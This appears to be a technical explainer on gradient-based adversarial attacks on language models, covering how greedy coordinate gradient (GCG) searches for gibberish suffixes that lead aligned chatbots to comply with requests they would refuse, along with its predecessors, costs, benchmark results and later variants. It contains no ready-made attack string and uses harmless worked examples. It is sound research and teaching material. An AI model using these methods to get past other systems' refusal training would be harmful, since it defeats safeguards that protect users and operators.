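# Gradient-based adversarial attacks on language models, worst-prompt evaluation and sensitivity to single-character changes

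## Tokens, refusals and adversarial inputs

A gradient-based adversarial attack on a language model is an automated search for text that changes the model's response in a way the attacker chooses. The attacker calculates how edits to the prompt would affect the probability of the wanted response, makes the edit that helps most, and repeats. The result is often a short string that looks like noise to a person. Adding this string to a request that a chatbot would normally refuse can lead the chatbot to comply. The best-known search is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. A model that answers a question correctly may also fail after a far smaller and more ordinary change to the prompt, such as a change to one character.

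Researchers study both effects as part of robustness, which is how well a model's behaviour holds up when its input changes. Both depend on how a language model turns text into numbers and back.

### From text to probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are usually words, parts of words or single characters. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives two reasons for not using whole words as tokens. Some languages, such as Chinese and Thai, don't put spaces between words. Also, the number of distinct words in a collection of text grows a little faster than the square root of the collection's length, so every fixed list of words leaves some out.

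The usual remedy is byte-pair encoding. The algorithm starts with single characters, merges the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a body of text, adds the merged pair to the vocabulary, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size (University of Washington, *Tokenization* lecture slides, 2026). Common words end up as one token each. Rare words are split into several pieces, at the extreme into characters or bytes (Columbia University, *COMS 4705* course notes). Punctuation marks generally get their own tokens, so an extra comma changes the sequence the model receives.

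Every token has a number in the vocabulary. In an example from *Transformers*, another chapter of the same textbook, the phrase "thanks for all the" becomes 5, 4000, 10532, 2224. These numbers are only labels, so token 5 is no closer in meaning to token 6 than to token 4000. The model therefore represents token 5 as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in position 5 and a 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the embedding matrix, a large table of learned numbers, picks out row 5, which is the token's embedding. The rest of the network computes with this embedding.

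The computation from the embeddings onward is arithmetic on continuous quantities, so we can compute gradients. A gradient is a list of how fast an output would rise or fall with a tiny change in each input.

At the other end, the network produces a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a newer draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". The scores 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Always picking the most probable token gives the same answer to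 the same prompt every time. Usually, though, the software draws at random according to the probabilities, so one prompt can produce a refusal on one run and an answer on the next.

The probability of a whole reply is the product of its next-token probabilities, each calculated with the earlier tokens of the reply already in place. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers take the negative logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. For a prompt $x$ and a target reply of three tokens $y_1, y_2, y_3$:

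$$-\log p(y_1,y_2,y_3 \mid x) = -\log p(y_1 \mid x) - \log p(y_2 \mid x,y_1) - \log p(y_3 \mid x,y_1,y_2)$$

Each term on the right is the log loss of one token. It is zero when the model gives that token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

Suppose a museum's chatbot has instructions to discuss only the museum, and a visitor asks it for a haiku about rain. The target is a reply that begins "Sure, here", which is three tokens. The table gives invented probabilities for the visitor's prompt and a changed version of it, along with their natural logarithms.

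| Target token | Probability, original prompt | Log loss | Probability, changed prompt | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| , | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| here | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| All three | 0.009 | 4.71 | 0.135 | 2.00 |

Nearly all of the original loss comes from "Sure", because the chatbot's most likely reply begins with an apology. After "Sure", the comma and "here" are fairly likely. The change to the prompt makes the target fifteen times as probable and lowers the loss from 4.71 to 2.00.

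Developers train a model by adjusting its weights, the learned numbers inside the network, to lower this loss on their training text. An attacker uses the same loss but keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the prompt to lower it on a chosen reply. When used this way, it is called the token-forcing loss.

### Chat templates and refusals

A chatbot is still a model that continues a sequence of tokens. Software formats that sequence as a conversation using a chat template, the fixed text and role markers placed around a user's message before the model reads it. A template typically starts with a system prompt, in which the operator sets the task and tone, then marks where the user's message begins, and ends with a marker that opens the assistant's reply. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* documentation gives the example of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, two chat models built on the same base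 model. Mistral-7B-Instruct encloses each user message in a pair of instruction markers, while Zephyr-7B puts a role marker in front of each message. Either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. Without the marker that opens the reply, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

The template also limits the attacker. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a user can type anything into the message but cannot change the markers or the earlier conversation. The marker for the assistant's reply therefore always comes between the attacker's last token and the model's first. Most earlier work on optimised prompts let the attacker control the tokens immediately before the output, which makes the attack much easier.

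Models learn to refuse through training, which Jurafsky and Martin divide into three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. In instruction tuning, developers train it further on examples of instructions and good responses. In preference alignment, they show it two possible continuations of the same conversation, one labelled as accepted and the other as rejected, and adjust its weights to favour the accepted one. In the textbook's example, a user asks how to embezzle money. The accepted reply declines and points out that embezzlement is a felony, while the rejected reply starts to explain how. When people supply the labels and developers use reinforcement learning to adjust the weights, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Papers on attacks often use "aligned" narrowly,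 to mean a model whose training discourages harmful output.

These stages shift the model's probabilities rather than adding a separate rule that blocks answers. After a harmful request, the opening words of a refusal become likely and the opening words of an answer become unlikely. The answer still has some probability, and a different prompt can raise it again. People found such prompts, known as jailbreaks, by hand before anyone automated the search. Carlini and colleagues mention an early one against ChatGPT, in which the user claimed to be a researcher who needed examples of what a language model should not say.

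### Adversarial examples in image recognition

The automated search has its roots in computer vision. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choice. In symbols, for an image $x$, a classifier $f$ and a wrong label $l$, they sought the change $r$ that solves

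$$\text{minimise } \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

where $m$ is the number of pixel values and the last condition keeps each of them within the valid range. An exact solution is generally out of reach, so they used an optimiser to approximate one. It worked on every network and every image they tried. They showed a random selection of photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled "ostrich" after changes that a person can hardly see. They named such inputs adversarial examples.

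Random changes of the same size as adversarial ones have almost no effect. On images of handwritten digits, optimised changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits barely readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple explanation of why adversarial changes affect a model's output more than random noise does. In a model that multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results, an attacker can move every input by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, upward where its weight is positive and downward where it is negative. The effects add up, and the output grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. With 10,000 inputs, an average weight size of 0.1 and a step of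 0.007, the output grows by 7. Random noise raises the output through some inputs and lowers it through others, so its average contribution is zero.

Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to each pixel, then moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

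$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the loss, $\theta$ the weights and $y$ the correct label. In their best-known demonstration, a picture of a panda gets a different label after a change about as large as the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. On handwritten digits, with a larger step of 0.25, one type of network that normally erred on about 1% of test images misclassified 89.4% of the altered ones, with an average confidence of 97.6%. After a decade of attacks, defences and competing explanations, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still starts from the same observation.

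### Why text is harder to attack

The fast gradient sign method requires every input to be adjustable by a small amount. A pixel value can change from 0.500 to 0.507, but a token can only be replaced by a different token. Token embeddings lie in a continuous space, so an attacker can calculate which direction would help, but a step in that direction almost always lands on a point that matches no token and that a user therefore couldn't type. Trying every combination is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ different strings of 20 tokens.

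Attacking text is easier than attacking images in one respect, because the change can be visible. An altered image has to look unaltered to count as a classic adversarial example, but a person attacking a chatbot from their own account has no one to hide the change from. They can append a block of nonsense, called an adversarial suffix, and leave the request itself as it was.

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues measured how much the discreteness of text matters to an attacker. They tried to make models emit specified toxic words in otherwise harmless conversations. ARCA and GBDA, two of the strongest text-optimisation methods then available, could choose 30 tokens of the prompt. Against Vicuna, a chat model with alignment training, ARCA succeeded at most 8% of the time and GBDA at most 1%. The team then used gradients on pixels to attack models that accept images as well as text, and succeeded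 every time on every system they tested. One of those systems, Mini GPT-4, passes its images to Vicuna with its weights unchanged, so the alignment training that had held up against the available text searches gave no protection against attacks through continuous inputs.

### Access and attack success rate

Both experiments were white-box, meaning the attackers had the model's weights and could compute its gradients. Anyone can get this access when a developer publishes a model's weights. In a black-box setting, as with most commercial chatbots, the attacker can only send prompts and see the outputs. A black-box attacker can still optimise a string on a published model and then try it on a closed one. Success on a model that the search did not use is called transfer, which Szegedy and colleagues had already found among image classifiers.

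The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests on which the attack is judged to have worked:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of requests with a successful attack}}{\text{number of requests tested}}$$

An attack success rate (ASR) means little without the conditions under which it was measured. ARCA's ASR against LLaMA, which had no explicit alignment training in this experiment, was 2% when the adversarial tokens came before the user's question and 61% when they came after. The rate also depends on the judge, which is the rule, model or person that decides whether an attack succeeded. Carlini and colleagues used a very simple judge that looked for the toxic word anywhere in the output. It counted as successes a handful of replies in which the model swore and then immediately said it was joking.

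### Average case, worst prompt and optimiser

Claims about robustness often conflate three kinds of performance. Average performance is measured over a typical set of prompts. Worst-prompt performance takes each query's lowest score across several natural phrasings with the same meaning. Adversarial performance is measured against an optimiser that can use any string, including gibberish.

The same model can have very different average, worst-prompt and adversarial scores. On a test of two questions, each in three phrasings, a model might get the first question right in all three and the second right in two. Its average would be five out of six, or 83%, but its worst-prompt score would be 50%, because it fails one phrasing of the second question. An optimiser might find strings that make it fail both questions, for a score of 0%. A high average is therefore a poor guide to the other two scores,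 and finding a gibberish string that makes the model fail is little evidence of how often ordinary users will run into trouble.

Which measure matters depends on the use. Average performance may be enough for a tool that suggests film titles. An operator who cannot control how customers phrase their questions should care about performance on the worst phrasing. Performance against an optimiser matters when someone has a reason to attack. The attacker may be the user, or an outsider who plants text in an email or web page that the model will later process (prompt injection). Carlini and colleagues add that engineers may want to know how a self-driving car behaves in the worst possible situation even if they do not expect anyone to try to crash it.

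An evaluator can compute the average and worst-prompt scores exactly for a given list of prompts, but cannot do the same for performance against an optimiser, because nobody can try every string. So although a successful attack proves that a weakness exists, a failed one may only mean that the search was poor.

Carlini and colleagues found a way to tell these cases apart. They took openings of text from Wikipedia and tried up to a million short token sequences in front of each, until they found one that made GPT-2, a small older model, produce a particular rare next token. They then gave ARCA and GBDA the same task, which was certain to have a solution. ARCA solved 11.1% of the cases and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, the rates rose only to 30.6% and 9.5%. The low success rates against Vicuna were therefore poor evidence that Vicuna was robust. Carlini and colleagues conjectured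 that a better search over text would get harmful output from aligned models, and later that year GCG did.

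## How greedy coordinate gradient search works

Most parts of GCG existed before 2023, and researchers had built several for other purposes. Zou and colleagues acknowledge this and credit the attack's reliability to how they combined known parts. The oldest part uses one gradient to estimate the effect of every possible replacement in a text.

### Ranking replacements with a gradient

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacked a classifier that sorted news stories into world, sports, business, and science and technology. The classifier processed text character by character, and the attack replaced characters until the classifier assigned the wrong category. The direct way to find the most damaging replacement is to run the classifier on every possible one. For a story of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70 symbols, this would take about 14,000 runs to choose a single replacement.

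HotFlip needs one run of the classifier and one gradient calculation. Each character enters the network as a one-hot vector, so replacing character $a$ at position $i$ with character $b$ lowers the entry for $a$ from 1 to 0 and raises the entry for $b$ from 0 to 1. The gradient contains a slope for every entry, including those of characters that do not appear in the text. The estimated change in the loss $J$ is the difference between two of these slopes:

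$$J(x_{i \to b}) - J(x) \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

The attacker computes this difference for every position and every possible replacement character, then picks the replacement with the largest difference. To make several replacements, HotFlip repeats the estimate within a beam search, which keeps a few of the best partial solutions at each step.

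In one example, the classifier labelled a sentence about the South African township of Soweto as world news with 57% confidence. Changing "mood" to "mooP" made it label the sentence as science and technology with 95% confidence. By changing at most 10% of the characters, the beam search made the classifier choose a wrong category with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of the stories. Ebrahimi and colleagues found it harder to fool a word-level classifier of film reviews. When they allowed only replacements likely to preserve the meaning, changing one or two words fooled it on just 2% of the sentences.

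In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues looked for a trigger, a short sequence of tokens that would cause the same error in front of any input, rather than a change fitted to one text. They averaged the gradient over a batch of inputs to rank each token by its estimated effect on the whole batch. They then ran a beam search over the top-ranked tokens for each position, working from left to right. The search scored each combination by its actual loss on the batch, whereas HotFlip adds up estimated changes.

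Wallace and colleagues reduced a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1% by adding three words to the front of each review. One word reduced it to 46%, and ten words to 13%. The researchers barred words that express an opinion, so the search could not simply add an insult.

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the same kind of search to study language models rather than to attack them. The aim was to find out what models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in blanks in a text, had learned during pretraining. A model's answer depends heavily on how the question is worded, and a bad wording can hide what the model has learned, so AutoPrompt searches for a good one. At each step it takes one position in the prompt, uses the gradient to list the $k$ tokens with the largest estimated benefit, runs the model once with each of them, and keeps the best.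 With a prompt found this way, RoBERTa classified 91.4% of a test set of film reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a prompt the researchers wrote by hand. The prompts found by the search read like lists of stray words, and Shin and colleagues remark that people would be unlikely to arrive at them by intuition.

### Optimising in a continuous space

Another approach lets the optimiser move freely among numbers and converts the result back into tokens afterwards. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, introduced GBDA (gradient-based distributional attack), which keeps a score for every vocabulary token at every position. The softmax function turns the scores at position $i$ into probabilities $\pi_{i,v}$, and the model receives a blend of all the token embeddings $E_v$, weighted by those probabilities:

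$$\bar{e}_i = \sum_{v} \pi_{i,v} \, E_v$$

The blend changes smoothly with the scores, so ordinary gradient descent works. GBDA also adds random noise to the scores (a technique called Gumbel-softmax), which makes each blend resemble a random draw of one token. At the end, the attacker draws real tokens from the optimised probabilities.

Guo and colleagues warn that a text drawn in the final conversion may fail even when the loss on the blends is low, so they draw repeatedly until one text works or they reach a limit. This was good enough for the classifiers they tested. For example, the accuracy of a BERT model on news stories fell from 95.1% to 2.5%.

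Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) designed PEZ, presented in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, to find prompts for image generators. PEZ keeps a continuous point in embedding space for each position in the prompt. At each step, it finds the real token nearest to each point, computes the gradient at those tokens, and uses that gradient to update the continuous points. Earlier methods replaced the points with the nearest tokens after every step. If a step was too short to reach a new token, the point returned to its starting position and the search stalled. In PEZ, short steps add up until a different token becomes the nearest. Given a picture, PEZ could find eight tokens that made an image generator produce similar pictures, in some tests about as well as a tool that used up to 77 tokens and a large bank of ready-made phrases.

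None of these methods was a reliable attack on a chatbot with alignment training. Carlini and colleagues measured low success rates on Vicuna using GBDA and ARCA, a token search that builds on HotFlip. They did not run HotFlip or the trigger search separately, because ARCA generalises both and performs better. They also did not test AutoPrompt or PEZ, so it was unclear whether either would have done better. Zou and colleagues later compared both with GCG.

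### The target reply

Any search of this kind needs a target text whose probability it can raise. Zou and colleagues give two reasons against using one specific answer as the target. In the example of the museum's chatbot and the visitor who wants a haiku about rain, this would mean writing a haiku and searching for a suffix that makes the chatbot produce exactly that one. Many other haikus would satisfy the visitor, and the model may assign some of them a far higher probability. A specific answer is also useless as a target for other requests, and Zou and colleagues wanted the option of searching for a universal suffix, one that works on many requests.

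GCG therefore targets only the opening of the reply, an agreement that restates the request, such as "Sure, here is a haiku about rain". The model then completes the reply because it conditions each new token on the ones before it, and text that opens by agreeing to a request usually goes on to fulfil it. Similarly, Carlini and colleagues had found that once a reply began with toxic language, the model continued to use it without further intervention from the attacker.

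Restating the request in the target keeps the reply on the subject. If the target were only "Sure", a suffix that meant "never mind, tell me a joke" would lower the loss very effectively, but the model would then tell a joke instead of answering the original request. Attacks through images had often succeeded with a single target token, but Zou and colleagues found that attacks through text needed the longer phrase.

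Write $x$ for the whole prompt, including the chat template, and $y_1, \dots, y_H$ for the tokens of the target. The quantity to minimise is the token-forcing loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(y_1,\dots,y_H \mid x)$$

The attacker may change only the tokens at the suffix positions. Because the target is known in advance, the software can append it to the prompt and compute all $H$ probabilities in one forward pass, a single run of the network from input to output. Checking a full reply would require generating it token by token. Newer attacks still use this objective. *SlotGCG* (Jeong, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) states it in the same form and treats GCG as the representative attack of its kind.

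A low loss does not guarantee success, because the model may begin with the target phrase and then refuse. The model may also comply without using that phrase, so an attack can succeed even when the loss is high.

### One iteration of the search

The search begins with a row of placeholder tokens as the suffix, then repeats five steps.

1. It runs the model on the current prompt followed by the target, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector at each suffix position. This gives one slope per vocabulary token per position.
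2. At each position, it lists the $k$ tokens with the most negative slopes. According to the gradient, these would lower the loss most.
3. It draws a random batch of $B$ candidates. For each one it picks a suffix position at random, picks a token at random from that position's list, and makes a copy of the prompt with that one replacement.
4. It runs the model on every copy and records the true loss.
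5. It keeps the copy with the lowest loss as the new prompt.

In the method's name, "coordinate" refers to a position in the suffix, and the search changes one position at a time. "Greedy" means that it takes the best available swap without looking ahead.

The slopes in the first step come from the embedding matrix. Let $d_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position $i$. Replacing the current token $x_i$ with the token $v$ moves the embedding from $E_{x_i}$ to $E_v$, so the estimated change in the loss is

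$$\mathcal{L}(x_{i \to v}) - \mathcal{L}(x) \approx (E_v - E_{x_i}) \cdot d_i$$

The dot means that we multiply matching entries and add the results. The term $E_{x_i} \cdot d_i$ is the same for every candidate at a position, so the ranking within a position depends only on $E_v \cdot d_i$, which is the slope for token $v$.

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers. The current token is at (0.2, 0.1), a candidate is at (0.4, 0.7), and the gradient $d_i$ is (0.5, −1.0). Swapping in the candidate changes the embedding by (0.2, 0.6), so the estimated change in loss is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−1.0) = −0.5. If the current loss is 2.0, the predicted loss is 1.5. A real embedding has thousands of entries, but the calculation is the same, and a computer can do it for the whole vocabulary at once.

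### A worked step

Suppose the search for the museum chatbot has reached a suffix with a loss of 2.0, so the target reply has a probability of $e^{-2.0}$, or about 0.14. The search has used the gradient to produce its lists and now has a very small batch of four candidates. The numbers are invented, and candidate C is the replacement from the calculation above.

| Candidate | Suffix position | Predicted loss | True loss |
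|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| B | 4 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| C | 11 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| D | 17 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

GCG selects C, which has the lowest true loss. The target's probability rises from 0.14 to $e^{-1.1}$, or about 0.33. A search that relied on the predictions alone would have selected A and reduced the probability to 0.10.

B and D would also have lowered the loss, but GCG applies only C. It computed the true losses for B and D using the old suffix, and after the token at position 11 changes, either of them might help more, help less or do harm. The next iteration starts by computing a new gradient.

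AutoPrompt, by contrast, chooses one position before it considers candidates. If it had chosen position 4 in this step, it could not have selected C, and B would have been the best available candidate in the table. It could have filled the rest of its batch with other tokens for position 4, but these might all have been worse than a good token at another position. Zou and colleagues describe this difference as seemingly minor but report that it had a surprisingly large effect, even when both methods evaluated the same number of candidates per step.

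If all four true losses had been above 2.0, the published algorithm would still have adopted the lowest of them. The loss can therefore rise from one iteration to the next. This loses some progress, but it can also move the search away from a suffix that no single swap improves. Some later implementations, such as the version of GCG in *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026), keep the old prompt when no candidate improves on it.

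### Why the gradient only proposes

In the worked step, the candidate with the best gradient score was the worst of the four. Such errors are expected because the gradient gives only the slope of the loss at the current token, which predicts the effect of a small change, as if one could blend in 1% of another token. A real swap replaces the whole embedding, and the loss can curve in any direction between the old embedding and the new one.

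*ADAPT* (2026) measured how accurate the gradient's estimate is. The swaps that improved the loss in GCG's batches were spread almost evenly over the ranks in its lists, whereas with an accurate estimate most would have come from the top. The paper also drew candidates without using the gradient and looked up their ranks afterwards. The very top of the ranking contributed more than its share of the improvements, so the gradient carries some information, but many improvements came from tokens ranked in the middle. These searches looked for text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a model, so the estimate may be somewhat better or worse in searches for text that overcomes a refusal.

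Because the ranking is this noisy, it makes sense to keep a long list of tokens for each position and sample from it at random, rather than test only the top few. The noise also makes the exact evaluation in the fourth step necessary. Designs from 2026 still propose candidates with an approximate ranking and then evaluate them exactly, even when they change other parts. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the true gradient with an approximation that takes less compute, but still chooses among the candidates by their exact losses.

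Researchers also combine gradients with direct evaluation to measure robustness without any harmful request. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) picks random positions in a text, uses the gradient to list 50 replacement tokens for each, and evaluates them directly to find the one that makes the resulting text least probable to the model. The original token stays among the options, so it is replaced only if that makes the text less probable. For every replacement, the experimenters also put a random token in the same position in a control text. Comparing the two texts separates the effect of the search from the effect of changing a token at all.

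### What the search costs

For their comparison of methods, Zou and colleagues used a suffix of 20 tokens, lists of 256 tokens per position, batches of 512 candidates and 500 iterations. The lists therefore held 20 × 256 = 5,120 candidates at each iteration, and the search evaluated a tenth as many. The whole run took 512 × 500 = 256,000 forward evaluations and 500 gradient calculations. The forward evaluations account for nearly all the computing time.

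With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix allows about 640,000 single-token swaps. Trying all of them at each iteration would take 320 million evaluations over the full run, 1,250 times as many as GCG uses.

Any particular candidate from the lists has just under a 10% chance of appearing in a batch of 512, so GCG usually misses the best swap available. It can still make progress as long as other useful swaps are common. If 10 of the 5,120 candidates would lower the loss, a batch has about a 63% chance of containing at least one of them. If 100 would, the chance exceeds 99.99%. The search slows towards the end of a run, when few swaps still help.

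In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) reported that an attack using two models took 513,000 model evaluations. That is 513 per model per iteration, which fits 512 candidates and one pass for the gradient. They estimated that GCG takes 100,000 to a million times as much computation as an attack on an image classifier, where one to five gradient calculations can be enough. They therefore proposed that tests of language models limit the attacker's number of model evaluations, instead of limiting visible change as is customary for images.

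### AdvBench and the first results

Zou and colleagues built a benchmark called AdvBench to test GCG. Its two parts both cover material such as threats, discrimination, misinformation and cybercrime. The first part contains 500 harmful strings, which are 3 to 44 tokens long and average 16. An attack succeeds only if the model outputs the string exactly. The second part contains 500 harmful behaviours written as instructions, and an attack succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to carry out the instruction. This criterion is looser and may need a person's judgement, although many evaluations approximate it by searching the reply for stock refusal phrases.

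The single-model experiments used the first 100 items of each part and two open chat models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. For the strings, the optimised tokens made up the whole user message. For the behaviours, they formed a suffix after the instruction, with a different suffix for each instruction. The table gives the attack success rates and the loss on the target strings.

| Model | Method | Exact strings | Loss on strings | Single behaviours |
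|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GBDA | 0% | 2.9 | 4% |
| Vicuna-7B | PEZ | 0% | 2.3 | 11% |
| Vicuna-7B | AutoPrompt | 25% | 0.5 | 95% |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 88% | 0.1 | 99% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GBDA | 0% | 5.0 | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | PEZ | 0% | 4.5 | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AutoPrompt | 3% | 0.9 | 45% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG | 57% | 0.3 | 56% |

Both models date from 2023, so these results are now outdated as a measure of chatbots, but they are still the clearest comparison of GCG with its predecessors.

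The methods differ most when the model must produce an exact string. In the behaviour test, the model can comply in its own words, and AutoPrompt already achieved this on Vicuna for 95 of 100 instructions, so GCG had little room to do better. An exact string requires every token to be correct, so small differences in loss matter a great deal. If the reported losses are averages per token, as is usual, AutoPrompt's loss of 0.5 on Vicuna corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.61, and GCG's 0.1 to 0.90. For a 16-token string, the probability of getting every token right is then about 0.0003 with AutoPrompt and 0.2 with GCG. The losses are averages over easy and hard strings, so they do not translate directly into success rates, but they show why a seemingly modest improvement in the optimiser raised the success rate from 25% to 88%.

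The evidence that GCG beats AutoPrompt is weaker for single behaviours than for exact strings. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG succeeded on 56% of 100 instructions and AutoPrompt on 45%. That difference is only about one and a half standard errors (treating the two results as independent samples), so it could be partly luck. On exact strings, the gap on the same model was 54 points.

The comparison with GBDA and PEZ has a different limitation, which is that both had a smaller computing budget than GCG. Zou and colleagues gave every method 500 steps, and let GBDA and PEZ optimise 16 sequences at a time and keep the best one. Each therefore had about 8,000 gradient calculations per target, while GCG had 256,000 forward evaluations. PEZ also had fewer steps than in its original use. Wen and colleagues ran it for 3,000 steps per picture, as did *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024). A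 larger budget might have raised the two methods' scores somewhat. AutoPrompt had the same batch size, list length and number of steps as GCG, so its much lower score on the strings is good evidence that searching all positions at once improves the results.

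## Faster and stronger search methods since 2023

GCG needs hundreds of thousands of model evaluations to find one suffix, and the suffix usually looks like noise. Researchers have tried to improve both the speed of the search and the readability of the suffix. *Claudini* (2026), which compared GCG and other search methods under a fixed computing budget, counts more than 30 methods derived from GCG. Many of them change one part of GCG's basic loop of proposing swaps, evaluating them and keeping the best.

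### The loss

The token-forcing loss never quite reaches zero, so GCG can spend swaps on raising the probability of a token that the model would already choose. GCG++, which *PAL* (2024) introduced, uses a margin loss instead. Carlini and Wagner designed this loss in 2017 for attacks on image classifiers. For the target token $y_t$ at position $t$, it compares the token's logit $z_{t,y_t}$ with the highest logit of any other token:

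$$\ell_t = \max\Big(0,\ \max_{v \neq y_t} z_{t,v} - z_{t,y_t} + \kappa\Big)$$

The loss is zero once the target token leads by the margin $\kappa$.

Suppose the museum chatbot's logits for the first token of its reply are 6.0 for "I", which would begin an apology, and 4.0 for "Sure", and all other logits are much lower. With a margin of 1, the loss is 6.0 − 4.0 + 1 = 3. If a swap raises the logit for "Sure" to 7.5, the loss for that token falls to zero, and the search can work on the rest of the target. The log loss would still be 0.20. The margin loss suits software that always picks the most probable token. If the software samples at random, a lead of 1.5 gives "Sure" a probability of only 0.82.

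GCG++ also adapts the target text to the model's output format and makes some smaller implementation changes.

### The search rule

In the worked step of the previous section, GCG applied candidate C and discarded B and D, although both also lowered the loss. A multi-coordinate update tests whether combining these swaps lowers it further. It starts with the best swap, adds the second best, then the third, and evaluates each merged prompt. Suppose the loss is 1.1 with C alone, 0.9 with C and B, and 1.3 with all three. The search keeps C and B, making two changes in one iteration with two extra evaluations.

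According to the summary in *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026), this update comes from I-GCG, an attack by Jia and colleagues that also changes the target phrase and the starting suffix. *Claudini* calls the multi-coordinate method MC-GCG and uses the name I-GCG for a different attack, by Li and colleagues. That attack changes the gradient used to rank replacements in two ways. It rescales the gradient as it passes back through the network's normalisation layers, and it adds a second loss computed from the model's activations (the numbers inside the network) at intermediate layers.

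MAC deals with the noise in the ranking by adding momentum. It ranks replacements with a running average of the gradients from successive iterations:

$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, g_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the current gradient, and $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight earlier gradients keep. Tokens that look good over several iterations therefore rank higher than tokens that look good once by chance. The drawback is that the earlier gradients were computed for suffixes the search has since replaced.

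*Breadth Beats Depth* runs several short searches and continues from selected suffixes, without changing the individual step. The rationale is that one long search may spend most of its time in an unpromising region.

### The cost of a step

Evaluating candidates takes nearly all of GCG's computing time, and many of the candidates make the loss worse. Probe sampling uses a second, much smaller model to discard bad candidates early. The small model scores the whole batch, and the model under attack (the target model) scores only a random sample of it. If the two models rank the sample similarly, the target model then evaluates only the few candidates that the small model ranked best. If the rankings differ, it evaluates more. A model with 0.5 billion weights does about a fourteenth of the arithmetic of one with 7 billion, so scoring the whole batch with the small model adds little computation.

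GCG-GPR, from *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, estimates the gradient with less computation. An ordinary gradient calculation runs forward through the network and then backward. GCG-GPR runs forward only to an intermediate layer, then uses a linear formula to estimate the gradient from the activations there. The researchers fit the formula in advance, using suffixes from GCG runs.

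On HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, GCG-GPR had an attack success rate of 19.4% against Llama-2-7B, compared with 17.2% for GCG. Against Qwen2.5-3B, the rates were 50.9% and 49.4%. Both differences are well within the margin of error. Random suffixes, chosen without any search, scored 8.1% against Llama and 5.9% against Qwen. The predicted gradient therefore seems to be about as useful as the real one, which makes sense given how roughly the real gradient ranks candidates. Wherever the attacks worked at all, GCG-GPR produced 2 to 2.4 times as many successes per second as GCG.

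That speed-up probably depends on small batches. A backward pass takes about as much arithmetic as two forward passes, so skipping the backward pass would save less than 1% in a search that evaluates 512 candidates per gradient. The formula also has to be refitted for each model and each kind of prompt.

### Searching among blends of tokens

A more radical change is to stop swapping tokens during the search. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) tested this with a harmless goal, finding a suffix that makes a model answer in German. With 20 freely adjustable embeddings in place of 20 suffix tokens, the method succeeded on 29 of 30 prompts with Gemma-2-2B and on 28 with Qwen3-1.7B. The paper concludes that the search over tokens was limiting the discrete version of its method. An attacker, however, still has to find a way to turn the embeddings back into tokens.

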